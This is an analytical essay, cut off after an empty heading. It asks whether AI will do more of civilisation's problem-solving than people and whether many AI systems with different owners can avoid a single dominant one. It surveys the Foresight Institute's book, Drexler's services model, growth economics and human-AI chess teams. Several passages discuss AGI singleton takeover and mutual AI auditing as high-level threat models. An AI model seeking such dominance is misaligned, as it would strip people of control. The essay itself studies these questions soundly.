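# Will AI Do More of Civilisation's Problem-Solving than People, and Can Many Intelligences Keep a Balance of Power?

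## The claim, where it comes from and what "contribution" can mean

People rarely solve hard problems alone. They rely on markets, laboratories, companies, courts and libraries, which combine the knowledge of many others, and for some decades they have also relied on machines. AI systems now do long stretches of this shared work with little supervision, which raises two long-term questions. Will machines do more of it than people? And if there are many powerful AI systems with many owners, can they stop any one system or owner from taking control of the rest?

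*Gaming the Future*, a 2022 book about cooperation by Allison Duettmann, Mark Miller and Christine Peterson, gives a short answer to both questions. Its publisher, the Foresight Institute, is a Californian non-profit that supports work on AI security, nanotechnology and other young technologies. Peterson co-founded the institute and Duettmann leads it. Miller is a computer scientist who has written about markets inside computer systems since the 1980s.

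### Three claims in one passage

The claim comes from a few sentences near the end of Foresight Institute's *9. Welcome New Players*. The chapter says that as machines grow more intelligent, what they add to civilisation "may well be more than the human contribution". It calls this "good news because we will need all the intelligence we can get". It also takes the view that civilisation, as a diversity of cooperating intelligences, can remain the setting for this without giving way to one artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks.

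These are separate claims, about quantity, benefit and balance. If one company's AI did most of the world's research, the quantity claim would be true and the balance claim probably false. Several evenly matched powers might hold one another in check while most people grew poorer, which would give balance without benefit. The world also had periods of balance before AI existed.

The quantity claim has no date or unit of measurement. The benefit claim is meant to support a sentence about the machines' share of problem-solving, but a need for more intelligence is a reason to want a larger total. The machines' share can rise because people do less. If people's output falls from 50 to 20 while the machines' stays at 30, the machines take the lead, but civilisation's total falls from 80 to 50. The balance claim is the most hedged of the three. It says only that the framework "can" survive, at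 least until future intelligences invent new ways of keeping the balance, provided that players can hold each other in check and the rest of the world stays much bigger than any single entity.

### Civilisation as a superintelligence

The passage rests on the view that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because its institutions combine many minds and so solve problems far beyond any single one. The fourth chapter, Foresight Institute's *4. Skim the Manual*, explains the mechanism with the example of a parcel. A customer can hand it over a counter with an address and some money without knowing anything about aircraft, schedules or barcodes, and the clerk doesn't need to know that it is a birthday present for the customer's father. Each uses the other's specialised knowledge without having to learn it. Chains of such requests can grow very long. The book also retells an essay in which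 Leonard Read traced a pencil back from the shop to the tree and found thousands of people in different countries, most of whom had never heard of one another and none of whom could have made the pencil alone.

Programmers build large software in much the same way. Each component keeps its own data, answers requests by its own internal rules and cannot tamper with another's contents. Foresight Institute's *2. Overview* takes this parallel literally and counts people, institutions and a growing number of software entities as players in civilisation. On this view, an AI system is one more specialist that makes and answers requests, and civilisation can admit it without changing its basic design.

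They also hold that this superintelligence serves human interests, since more and more of its dealings are voluntary, with each party taking part because it expects to gain by its own standards. A state of the world B is "Pareto-preferred" to a state A if somebody prefers B to A and nobody prefers A to B. Parties who are free to refuse will tend to agree only to moves of this kind, and over time many small moves carry everyone towards states they like better. On this account, civilisation moves in a direction without having a goal of its own, as a plant grows towards light. They cite as evidence that around 1820 nine in ten people lived on less than $1.90 a day, and by 2015 only about one in ten did.

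The definition requires that nobody prefer the old state, but a free bargain ensures this only for the two parties who make it. A factory and its customers can both gain while the neighbours breathe the smoke. The poverty figures come from two centuries in which employers needed human work for nearly everything, so we cannot conclude from them that the same arrangements would keep serving people after machines contributed more.

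### From *Engines of Creation* to AI services

Two years later, Duettmann released a simplified version of the book, *Gaming the Future* (Duettmann, 2024), which credits its key ideas to Miller's work with Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early writing on nanotechnology. Drexler had stated a version of the balance claim in *Engines of Creation* (1986). In the line that the Foresight Institute book quotes, he argues briefly by analogy that since memes (ideas that spread by copying) control other memes and institutions control other institutions, "AI systems can control AI systems".

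Miller and Drexler (1988) set out a fuller theory in *Markets and Computation*, which proposed "agoric systems", named after the Greek word for a marketplace. In these systems, the owners of storage space and processor time charge programs for using them. Each program passes its costs on to whoever asked for its services and may add a royalty, so the final user pays for the whole chain. Miller and Drexler expected that people would buy services from programs, and that a program able to judge results could hire a person when a problem called for human knowledge.

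In the same paper, Miller and Drexler argue that human society is the most intelligent system now known. People with different skills, guided by market incentives, together achieve things that only a superhuman genius could achieve alone. No single person could match the computer industry, which is only a small part of society. Miller and Drexler separate this idea of intelligence from consciousness and will. They consider a society intelligent to the extent that it can achieve goals that individuals set for it, measured by the range of goals, the speed and the efficiency. A companion paper, *Comparative Ecology*, turns this test into a thought experiment in which something is placed in a box, and problems and rewards are passed through a window. A box of algae and fish will "solve" very little beyond turning light into chemical energy. A box containing an intelligent person will solve more,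 and one containing an industrial civilisation vastly more.

One objection is that committees, crowds and electorates often behave stupidly. Miller and Drexler reply that human beings have intestines as well as brains, and nobody judges a person's intellect by the intestines. This reply is a little too broad, because it could be used to dismiss any collective failure, including wars and financial panics, which do affect how many problems a society solves.

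Drexler later applied the approach to advanced AI under the name Comprehensive AI Services. Most earlier writers had pictured superintelligence as the mind of a rational agent pursuing a goal. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a technical report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, started instead from how people produce AI systems and what they use them for. Drexler's slides for a January 2019 workshop talk, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, give the steps. AI systems come out of research and development, which consists of tasks. Because AI systems perform tasks, developers can automate AI development piece by piece, and the technology then speeds up its own improvement. The result is a set of services that covers everything people do, including developing new services. None of these steps involves a single general mind. "Comprehensive" describes the breadth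 of the whole set of services, whereas "general" in "artificial general intelligence" describes the breadth of one system. Agents can still exist in this model, but Pablo (2022), in a wiki entry for the Effective Altruism Forum, describes agency as an optional capability of a service.

If Drexler is right, machines could do most of civilisation's problem-solving without any one of them being in a position to rule. The Foresight Institute authors borrow this idea, which depends on a condition they state themselves, that an all-purpose system should offer little advantage over an ecosystem of specialists. The market has since moved some way from that picture, and a handful of general-purpose models now underlie a great many separate services. A single company that supplied all the services would also have enormous power, whether or not any of its products counted as an agent.

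### The singleton and the social picture

The rival picture is the singleton, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a single agent or organisation with final power over the whole world. A singleton could be a machine or a world government with no effective rival. The Foresight Institute authors use a narrower notion, the AGI singleton, which is an AGI that dominates the world and replaces civilisation as the framework within which intelligence matters. They fear that such a machine would have the wrong goals and that rivals who saw it coming would have reason to strike first.

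The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar world. Arnold and Dakara's wiki entry *Multipolar Scenarios*, which refers to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, defines a multipolar scenario as one in which no single AI or agent takes over. For questions about balance, a stricter definition works better, in which several powers exist and none can overrule all the others. A world where one leader could take over tomorrow but has not yet done so meets the first definition but not the stricter one.

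Two recent restatements favour many intelligences. One is a talk that E. Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, gave at Harvard on 19 November 2025, reported in the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*. Weyl argued that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years in corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. One example was the Japanese Kaizen system after the Second World War, in which factory workers received carefully chosen information about the wider production process and became better at improving their own step of it. Weyl also warned engineers that digital systems built apart from people lack the feedback that would keep them stable, and are less useful because they fit badly into production. If so much of the value lies in the connection between people and machines, it may be hard to say how much each contributes.

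*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026), an essay by three members of a Google research team that also appeared in *Science*, makes a bolder forecast. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap in intelligence to come from eight billion people dealing with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of AI agents (systems that carry out a task over many steps, using tools and acting on the results), so most of the minds involved would be machines. They think the idea of a single machine mind improving itself to godlike intelligence is "almost certainly wrong". On their reading of history, earlier leaps came from new forms of social organisation such as language, writing, law and bureaucracy. For example, a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts did not understand what they did for the economy as a whole, and in that sense the accounting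 system was cleverer than the scribe.

Their experimental evidence comes from inside single models. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other co-authors studied DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They found that the written reasoning resembled a debate among several viewpoints, and that strengthening this pattern improved accuracy on hard problems. This tells us something about reasoning, but it gives little support to the claim that many intelligences can keep a balance of power. The viewpoints in such a debate share one set of trained parameters and one owner, so a singleton could reason this way too.

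The essay proposes a programme for keeping a balance of power. The main method of making AI systems behave today is to train each one on people's judgements of its answers. Evans and colleagues liken this to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that it can stretch to billions of agents. They want institutions whose roles stay the same whoever fills them, like the judge, attorneys and jury in a court. They also want AI systems with different owners to audit one another. For example, a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring algorithm for discrimination.

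The network scientist Petter Holme, an admirer of Evans's work, was unconvinced. In *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future* (2026), Holme pointed out that groups produce collective stupidity as well as collective intelligence, and that academic science already shows diminishing returns. Holme suggested that past surpluses of collective intelligence may have produced the knowledge on which companies train AI, and that collective intelligence and stupidity may now roughly cancel out, but did not claim to know that they do. Holme advised finding out, and no longer arguing from analogies with human society, because developers may soon optimise AI agents into something that doesn't resemble one. That advice applies to the whole line of thought since 1986, which relies heavily on the analogy.

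### Three ways to measure a contribution

None of these writers gives a rule for dividing credit between people and machines. Miller and Drexler's test measures everything in the box as a whole. One can compare two parties inside it by their effort, marginal effect or income.

Effort is the work a party puts in, such as hours, steps or lines of code. It is easy to record, but a wasteful system that makes a thousand failed attempts for every success will score very well. Marginal effect is how much less people and machines would solve if that party disappeared and everyone else stayed. This comes closest to the ordinary meaning of "contribute", but researchers have to estimate it from experiments or models because nobody can observe the world without that party. Income is what a party earns. Accountants track it closely, but it depends on scarcity and ownership as much as on usefulness, and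 an AI system's earnings go to its owner.

Suppose that, out of 100 problems, people alone can solve 40, AI alone can solve 70, and the two together can solve 80. Removing the people lowers the total from 80 to 70, so their marginal contribution is 10. Removing the AI lowers it from 80 to 40, so the AI's marginal contribution is 40. These contributions add up to only 50 of the 80 problems solved. In the simplest case, where working together creates no new abilities, either party could solve the other 30 alone, so they still get solved when only one party is removed.

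The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides all 80 between the parties. The parties join one at a time, and each one's share is the amount it adds on joining, averaged over the possible orders. If people join first, they add 40 and the AI adds another 40. If the AI joins first, it adds 70 and people add 10. The people's share is therefore (40 + 10) / 2 = 25, and the AI's is (40 + 70) / 2 = 55.

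| | People | AI | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved alone | 40 | 70 | 110 |
| Marginal contribution | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Shapley value | 25 | 55 | 80 |

The AI leads by 30 on every line because, with only two parties, the gap always equals the difference between what each can solve alone. But the proportions vary. People have 20 per cent of the summed marginal contributions and 31 per cent of the Shapley total.

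With more than two parties, the two measures can even rank the parties differently. Suppose two rival companies each own an AI, and both systems can solve the same 70 problems. If either system disappears, the other can still solve those problems and the total stays at 80, so each has a marginal contribution of zero, while people's is still 10. Yet the Shapley values are 20 for people and 30 for each AI. Each AI therefore ranks below people by marginal contribution but above them by Shapley value. The two AIs together still have a marginal contribution of 40, so a claim that "AI contributes more" needs to specify whether it refers to the loss of a single system or of all of them.

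Share of effort can also differ from marginal effect. Suppose a project has 1,000 steps and yields nothing until all of them are complete. AI does 950 steps and people do 50. Measured by effort, AI has contributed 95 per cent. But without either party the output would be zero, so their marginal contributions are equal, and so are their Shapley values.

Measuring contribution by income can reverse the result again. Miller and Drexler expected competition to push the price of knowledge-based services down towards the cost of the computing. In the example of the two rival companies, suppose competition pushes the price down to a computing cost of one dollar per problem, while the ten problems that only people can solve need scarce specialists who charge fifty dollars each. The AI companies solve 70 problems, seven-eighths of the total, and take in $70, about an eighth of the income. The specialists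 solve ten and take in $500.

All these calculations give every problem equal weight, but problems are seldom equally important. If the ten problems that only people can solve in the original example each count five times as much as the others, the marginal contributions become 50 for people and 40 for AI.

Contribution, on any of these measures, differs from the power to decide. Draught horses once did most of the pulling on farms but had no say in what the farmer planted. In the box thought experiment, problems and rewards come in through the window, and whoever stands there chooses which problems matter and what a solution earns, even if they have never solved one. A program that hires a person to work something out is in the same position, because it makes the decisions while the person contributes the solution.

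A contribution can give the contributor power if they can withhold it. When two AI companies compete, neither gains power this way, because a customer cut off by one can switch to the other and lose nothing. If the companies merge or quietly agree to act together, that customer could lose 40 of the 80 solutions, even though the machines solve the same number of problems as before.

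## Economic models of the human and machine shares

In what economists call a task model, producing anything, whether a car or a theorem, requires completing a list of tasks. A project of 1,000 steps that yields nothing until all of them are complete is a small example. At first people do all the tasks. Machines take over a task once they can do it more cheaply, and people move to the tasks that remain. The economist Joseph Zeira published a simple version in 1998, and later economists have used the idea to work out how output and income change as machines take over more of the list.

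### The speed-up from automating part of the work

Suppose a research project takes people 100 hours. Machines then take over tasks that used to fill 52 of those hours, and do them instantly and for nothing. People have 48 hours of work left per project, so in the time that one project used to take they can finish 100/48, or about 2.1. If machines take over a share s of the working hours at no cost, then

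speed-up = 1 / (1 − s)

Automating a share s of the work speeds it up by a factor of about 1.6 when s = 0.38, about 2.1 when s = 0.52, and about 17 when s = 0.94. The last few hours matter most, because going from 94 to 97 per cent doubles output, just as automating the first half of the work does.

If the machines vanished at s = 0.52, people could still do every step themselves, but output would fall from 2.1 projects to one, a loss of 52 per cent. The machines' marginal contribution is therefore equal to their share, s. Until machines can do the last step, losing people would stop all output, so an AI that did 94 per cent of the work would still have a slightly smaller marginal contribution than people.

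The formula gives an upper limit, because machines take time to do the work and people have to check the results. If the automated part still takes 1/k of its old time, the speed-up is 1 / (1 − s + s/k), known as Amdahl's law. Blekhman's *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)* gives the example of a project in which literature review and hypothesis generation take 5 per cent of the timeline. Doing them a hundred times faster shortens the project by less than 5 per cent. Even at s = 0.94, if checking takes a tenth as long as the work once did, the speed-up drops from about 17 to 6.5.

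Working hours also differ from calendar time. Blekhman points to peer review, where revisions can take years. A scientist who runs many projects at once can finish more of them each year despite these delays, but no single result arrives sooner. The share s has to be measured, and Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) uses 207,000 research sessions to build scenarios of this kind.

### A hundred times as much machine work

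In the speed-up formula no step can stand in for another. Economists relax this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, a number that says how easily one input can replace another. At σ = 0 the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left ones are useless. As σ grows very large they become interchangeable. Let M be the amount of machine work and H the amount of human work, both in hours at the standard of a skilled person. With equal weights, output is

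Y = (½Mʳ + ½Hʳ)^(1/r), where r = (σ − 1)/σ

At σ = 1 the formula turns into the square root of M × H. If each input earns what one more unit of it adds to output, the machines' share of income is

Mʳ / (Mʳ + Hʳ)

Now let M = 100H. If the elasticity is 0.5, r is −1, so the machine term is a hundredth of the human term and machines earn 0.01/1.01, or about 1 per cent of income. If the elasticity is 2, r is ½, so the machine term is ten times the human term and machines earn 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

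| Elasticity of substitution | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output when M = H = 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Output when M = 100 and H = 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30.25 |
| Machines' share of income | 1% | 50% | 91% |
| Output lost without machines | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| Output lost without people | 100% | 100% | 17% |

In every column with M = 100, machines do a hundred times as much work as people, but AI exceeds people by income only in the last column. Removing either side causes the same loss at the two lower elasticities, because neither can produce anything alone. Knowing that AI did 99 per cent of the world's thinking would therefore not be enough to tell whether people had become nearly irrelevant or were the scarcer of two inputs that all production needed.

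*Gaming the Future* argues that more machine intelligence is good news because civilisation needs all the intelligence it can get. At an elasticity of 0.5, a hundredfold increase in machine work does not quite double output. After that increase, a further 1 per cent of machine work would add about 0.01 per cent to output, while a further 1 per cent of human work would add 0.99 per cent. More machine intelligence would still help, but nearly all of the unmet need would be for the kind that machines cannot supply.

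### Weak links

Zeira's model sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at one, in which case automation raises both growth and the machines' share of income. But both stayed fairly stable in the United States over most of the twentieth century, even though automation continued throughout. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), account for this by setting the elasticity below one, so that the slowest tasks, which economists call weak links, hold back total output. The machines in their model are capital of every kind, from tractors to software.

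They let β be the share of tasks that machines do, K the amount of capital and L the amount of labour. The ratio of machine income to human income is then

(β / (1 − β))^(1/σ) × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

When σ is below one, giving machines new tasks raises their share of income, while adding more machines to the tasks they already do lowers it by making that work cheap. With σ = 0.5, half the tasks automated and K = 100L, the ratio is 0.01, as in the earlier example. If the automated share of tasks rises to 90 per cent, the ratio rises to 0.81 and machines earn 45 per cent of income. If capital then grows another hundredfold with no new automation, their share of income falls below 1 per cent.

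In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year. Their share of tasks approaches 100 per cent, but their share of income settles at about a third. People concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks and still earn the other two-thirds. This result holds only if automation is the only kind of technical progress, and if machines take over tasks fast enough relative to investment, their share of income goes to 100 per cent instead.

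They apply the same equations to research. If machines do a fixed fraction of research tasks, new ideas come faster for a time, but long-run growth still depends on the number of researchers. If machines keep taking over more tasks, the same researchers concentrate on those that remain, and growth can rise. An explosion, in which output becomes infinite in a finite time, requires machines to do every task if the elasticity is below one. If the elasticity is exactly one, automating a large enough share of tasks can be enough.

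Charles Jones has developed the argument further in recent papers. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he writes that computers can invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. The large gains come only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. In a passage quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), Jones also observes that the computer on a desk today is about 100 million times as powerful as the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near 100 million times as productive.

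The most detailed version is in Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (draft of 29 March 2026), which sets the elasticity between tasks at 0.3. Published estimates of how easily capital replaces labour mostly lie between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these as upper bounds for σ, because the estimates include the effect of switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of income in American business rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent in the late 1990s and has since dropped to 3.0 per cent, while computing power grew enormously. An elasticity below one predicts this fall, but computers did a limited range of tasks in those decades. In this model, a machine that can take on new tasks raises β, which pushes the income share up.

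Jones and Tonetti also ask how much output would grow if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a share s of costs. Output would be multiplied by

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

At σ = ½ the exponent is one, and the expression has the same form as the speed-up formula, except that s is a share of costs instead of hours. Software is about 2 per cent of American output, so infinitely good software would add about 2 per cent. If machines became infinitely good at mental work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by a little under 20 per cent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 per cent at ½, and it would more than triple at ¾.

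The gains are small partly because the calculation simplifies by holding the other two-thirds of the economy fixed, so workers whose tasks are automated do not move to other work. The automated third accounts for half of all labour income. If those workers moved to the tasks that people still do and doubled the labour on them, the same equation would give a gain of about 48 per cent at σ = 0.3. That is much larger, though still modest for infinite productivity in a third of the economy.

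Jones and Tonetti simulate two futures. In one, machines keep improving at the rate they have across American business since 1950, and average income in 2060 is only 13 per cent above its old trend. In the other, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people.

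The long-run division of income depends on who does the last few tasks. If people must always do 3 per cent of tasks, the machines' share of income eventually falls to zero, even though machines do the other 97 per cent. If the human fraction keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, the machines' share settles at a little over a third. If machines take over every task, they receive all the income. In the slower simulation, growth is indistinguishable across the three cases for the next 75 years, so nobody could tell from growth figures during that time which case was coming.

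Their historical data are also rough. To measure what share of tasks machines did in each decade, they asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list essential tasks and estimate when machines took over each one. They themselves call this measurement "heroic". On their baseline figures, freezing the set of automated tasks in 1950 would have eliminated 87 per cent of American business's later productivity growth. The loss is 57 per cent with an elasticity of 0.1 and 134 per cent with an elasticity of 0.5, and a loss above 100 per cent would mean that productivity had fallen.

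Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes most of the gap between economists and AI companies to the idea of weak links. Coey quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which output was 4 per cent higher by 2040 and a growth explosion might be detectable after 2100. Bayesian Investor's July critique, *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives the paper's fastest case as growth of 13 per cent a year by 2040. The critic expects at least 30 per cent, on the view that automation will come sooner. Because the paper's forecasts changed so much between drafts, they are best read as illustrations of how weak links limit growth.

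### When machines can do every essential task

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist who also advises Anthropic on economics, asks what an economy looks like after machines can do everything. The paper assumes that every kind of work can be done with some finite amount of computing, including physical work through robots and social work such as therapy, and that the total supply of computing grows without limit.

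Restrepo then divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Output cannot rise indefinitely unless bottleneck work expands too or becomes infinitely valuable. Growing food, producing energy and advancing science are likely examples. Supplementary work can stay fixed while the economy grows. Restrepo's examples include crafts, hospitality and perhaps academic economics.

The main result is that machines eventually take over all bottleneck work, though people may still work alongside them. People do not keep a specialism in the bottleneck tasks they do relatively best, as the textbook theory of trade might suggest they would. If people kept half of the essential tasks, output from the machines' half would grow with the supply of computing, while output from the human half could not. An extra hour on the human tasks would become more and more valuable, until it was worth using computing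 for them, however much they needed.

After that point, human and machine work simply add up. If Q is the supply of computing and E is the amount of computing it would take to replace everything people do, then in the case where all work is essential

Y = A × (Q + E)

where A is the output from one unit of computing. The people's share is E/(Q + E). If E is 10 and Q is 10, people contribute half. If Q grows to 990, they contribute 1 per cent. Here all three measures of contribution agree. People do 1 per cent of the work in computing units, earn 1 per cent of the income, and would take 1 per cent of output with them if they left. As computing grows, labour's share tends to zero, although wages stay above zero. If half of us stopped working today, Restrepo writes, the economy would collapse, but in that world "we would not be missed".

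Restrepo puts the peak capacity of the world's computers at about 10²¹ operations per second and that of a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the computers together match between a thousand and a hundred thousand brains. One estimate of what is possible in the very long run is 10⁵⁴ operations per second, which would make the capacity of eight billion brains negligible by comparison. However, the brain figures are a proxy for the computing needed to replace people's work, which depends on the software. A good program may need far less computing than a brain for one job and far more for another.

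In a second version, machines also do all the scientific work. The growth of computing then sets the growth of knowledge and output. If computing grows at a rate g, output grows at g × (1 + 1/b), where b measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find. With g at 30 per cent a year and b at 3, output grows at 40 per cent a year. That would be extraordinary by past standards, but the rate would hold steady rather than keep rising.

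Restrepo and the weak-link papers agree that slow essential tasks hold back total output, though their conclusions seem opposed. They differ on whether machines will ever do the last of those tasks at a finite cost. When Jones and Tonetti assume that they will, the machines' share of income goes to 100 per cent in their model too. Jones and Tonetti also simulate the coming decades, while Restrepo mostly describes an undated limit.

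The weak-link models and Restrepo's model also treat the supply of machines differently. In the weak-link models, people invest part of output in new capital, so higher output leads to more machines, which raise output further, and full automation can lead to explosive growth. Restrepo sets the growth rate of computing from outside the model, which removes that feedback loop. Trammell and Korinek, in a survey of growth under transformative AI, conclude that machines able to do all production, and so reproduce themselves, would sharply raise growth and lower labour's share. Automating research alone might not be enough to have these effects.

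A published reply by Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, mainly criticises the two starting assumptions. They argue that some work is valuable because a person does it. Spectators want to watch human athletes struggle, for example, and no amount of computing replaces that. They concede that this may not matter much for growth, since output can grow without machines doing everything, as long as they take over a large enough set of tasks. Scarce materials are a more serious problem. If production needs rare minerals as well as work, doubling people and computing no longer doubles output.

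Thompson and colleagues also doubt that computing will keep growing cheaply. The yearly improvement in microprocessor performance per dollar fell from 48 per cent in 1994–2004 to 8 per cent in 2008–2013. In language models, better algorithms have more than compensated. Between 2014 and 2023 they were worth a 22,000-fold increase in computing, compared with a 45-fold increase from more efficient hardware. But algorithms have limits too. Machines may also be able to do a task long before it pays to use them. One study of jobs that computer vision could already do estimated that, even if the cost of automation halved every year, employers would for decades still save money by using people.

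### When AI research effort passes human effort

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse try to estimate how soon machines could overtake people in research. They define AI research effort as the number of remote human researchers it would take to make the same contribution, and estimate how fast it is growing. The cost of running a model of a given ability had been falling about tenfold a year, and the computing available for running models had been growing about 2.5-fold. Together, these trends let developers run about 25 times as many copies each year, while the effort of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year.

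With growth rates so far apart, the starting gap has little effect on when AI effort catches up with human effort. If AI effort starts at 1/G of human effort, it catches up after ln G / ln(25/1.04) years. A thousandfold gap closes in just over two years and a millionfold gap in a little over four. If AI effort grew only fivefold a year, the same gaps would take about four and a half years and nine years to close.

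MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably match human research effort within two decades, and quite possibly within one. They base this estimate mainly on how quickly AI's abilities had improved by March 2025, not on the calculation above. In about 18 months, models had gone from near-random guessing on a test of doctoral-level science questions to beating experts. The length of machine-learning tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every seven months, which would bring month-long tasks within reach in three to six years.

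The 25-fold rate is based on the number of copies, so it relies on the assumption that more copies can do more of what research needs. If a hundred thousand systems can all write code but none can choose a research question, people still have to choose it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this distinction in a model of AI research, where better technology both increases the research work done per unit of computing and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. With an elasticity below one, only the second effect can remove the bottleneck. MacAskill and Moorhouse anticipate this objection and correctly note that developers can also use their gains to build smarter models instead of running more copies, but their 25-fold figure doesn't measure how fast that would shrink the share of tasks that only people can do.

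They then calculate what would happen after parity. Their equation includes two kinds of diminishing returns: ideas get harder to find as a field advances, and researchers working in parallel duplicate one another's efforts. To fit a century of progress at the recent rate into one decade, total research effort would have to grow about 600-fold, or nearly double every year. Even in their conservative scenario, AI effort after parity grows fivefold every year. Over a decade, that is a ten-million-fold increase, enough for over three hundred years' worth of progress.

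Diminishing returns also determine whether AI can speed up its own development without more hardware. The process slows down unless each doubling of research effort at least doubles software performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate a roughly even chance of a self-sustaining acceleration, and their conservative scenario does not include one.

The hardest objection is that research needs experiments, which require laboratories, materials and people to handle them, and adding more minds doesn't make cells grow faster. MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this will slow progress, but reply that AI could plan experiments far more carefully, replace some with simulations and eventually run others with robots. They also argue that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if particle physics didn't advance at all. This last reply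 works if fields can advance separately. It is weaker for a new medicine, which needs chemistry, manufacturing and a clinical trial, because advances in chemistry can't make up for a missing trial.

How much experiments matter again depends on the elasticity. A note to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* combines thinking and physical inputs with an elasticity of one, and gives thinking a weight of 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, thinking has to grow about 9,300-fold to have the effect of a 600-fold rise in everything, and it easily grows that much in the conservative scenario. At an elasticity of 0.5, with the same 70 per cent share, even infinite thinking would raise research effort only 3.3-fold (1/(1 − 0.7)). Lowering the elasticity from one to one-half therefore puts a century of progress in a decade out of reach until physical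 inputs grow as well.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated the number for AI research itself, where it measures how easily AI developers can replace computing for experiments with researchers' thinking. In their baseline model, the two replace each other well. When they allowed for the need to run experiments at the scale of the newest AI models, the estimate dropped to about zero, meaning that more thinking achieves little without more computing. The result depends on which of the two economic models is used, and both estimates rest on limited data on research computing and wages.

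### The quantities that need measuring

Economic models show what follows from a set of assumptions. For example, they show that machines could do most of the work without earning most of the income. The models' inputs have to be estimated separately, and the automated share s is the easiest to get wrong, because lists of tasks that AI can do usually ignore how often it fails and how long people spend checking its work. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts AI productivity forecasts in half* reports that Anthropic first estimated AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to American productivity growth. After counting failures, the company cut this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points, without yet allowing for bottleneck tasks.

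Better records could settle s fairly soon. The elasticity is harder to estimate because it describes what would happen if machine work became much more abundant than ever, and past data cover only a narrow range. Experiments that give some teams more AI while holding their other resources fixed would help. So would tracking a list of tasks that only people can do, to see how quickly it shrinks and whether the remaining tasks are a random mix or a few steps that are hard to automate, such as choosing problems, handling materials and taking responsibility for a decision.

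None of these measurements would help much in assessing the balance of power. M is a total in all these models, so output is the same whether a thousand firms own the machines or one does. The income shares, however, depend on competition. At an elasticity of 0.5, a single owner who could withhold all machine work might bargain for far more than 1 per cent of income.

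## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

Experiments can supply some of the figures economic models need for how much people and machines each add to a result. The most informative experiments give the same task to people alone, AI alone and people working with AI. Subtracting the AI's score from the team's gives the people's marginal contribution on that task, and subtracting the people's score from the team's gives the AI's.

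Few experiments test people alone, AI alone and the two together. A trial that compares doctors who have an AI with doctors who don't can show what the AI adds, but not what the doctors add, because it doesn't test the AI without them. A contest between an AI and a professional shows which does better alone, but the one that does worse might still improve the other's results if they worked together. Researchers also need to decide at random who gets the AI. People who choose to take up a new tool tend to be keener or more productive already, so simply comparing users with non-users tends to overstate the tool's effect.

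### Chess teams

Chess has the longest record of people and machines playing both separately and together. In 1997 IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The next year, in León, Spain, Kasparov tried "advanced chess", in which both players may consult a computer during the game, and drew 3–3 with Veselin Topalov. He had beaten Topalov 4–0 at ordinary rapid chess a month earlier. Much of Kasparov's advantage disappeared when both players had a machine to do the calculating.

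In 2005 the website Playchess ran a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and computers. Strong players with ordinary laptops did better than Hydra, a machine built for chess, and the winners were two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, who used three computers. Their skill was in handling the programs, for instance choosing which positions to examine for longer. Kasparov (2010), in *The Chess Master and the Computer*, concluded that a weak player with a machine could beat a strong player with a machine by using a better process.

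People therefore still improved on the machines' play eight years after the best machine overtook the best person. They did so by recognising positions that the programs misjudged, but this advantage faded over the following decade or so as programmers removed most of those weaknesses. Today's engines play far better than any world champion, and a person who overrules one will usually choose a worse move. The change is hard to date exactly because freestyle events had become rare by then. In correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines, nearly all top games end in draws, so even a player who does add something has little chance to show it.

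Chess is unusually easy to hand over completely to AI because its rules are fixed and its results are undisputed. Nobody has to decide which game is worth playing, gather data or convince others of the result.

### When the team does worse than its better member

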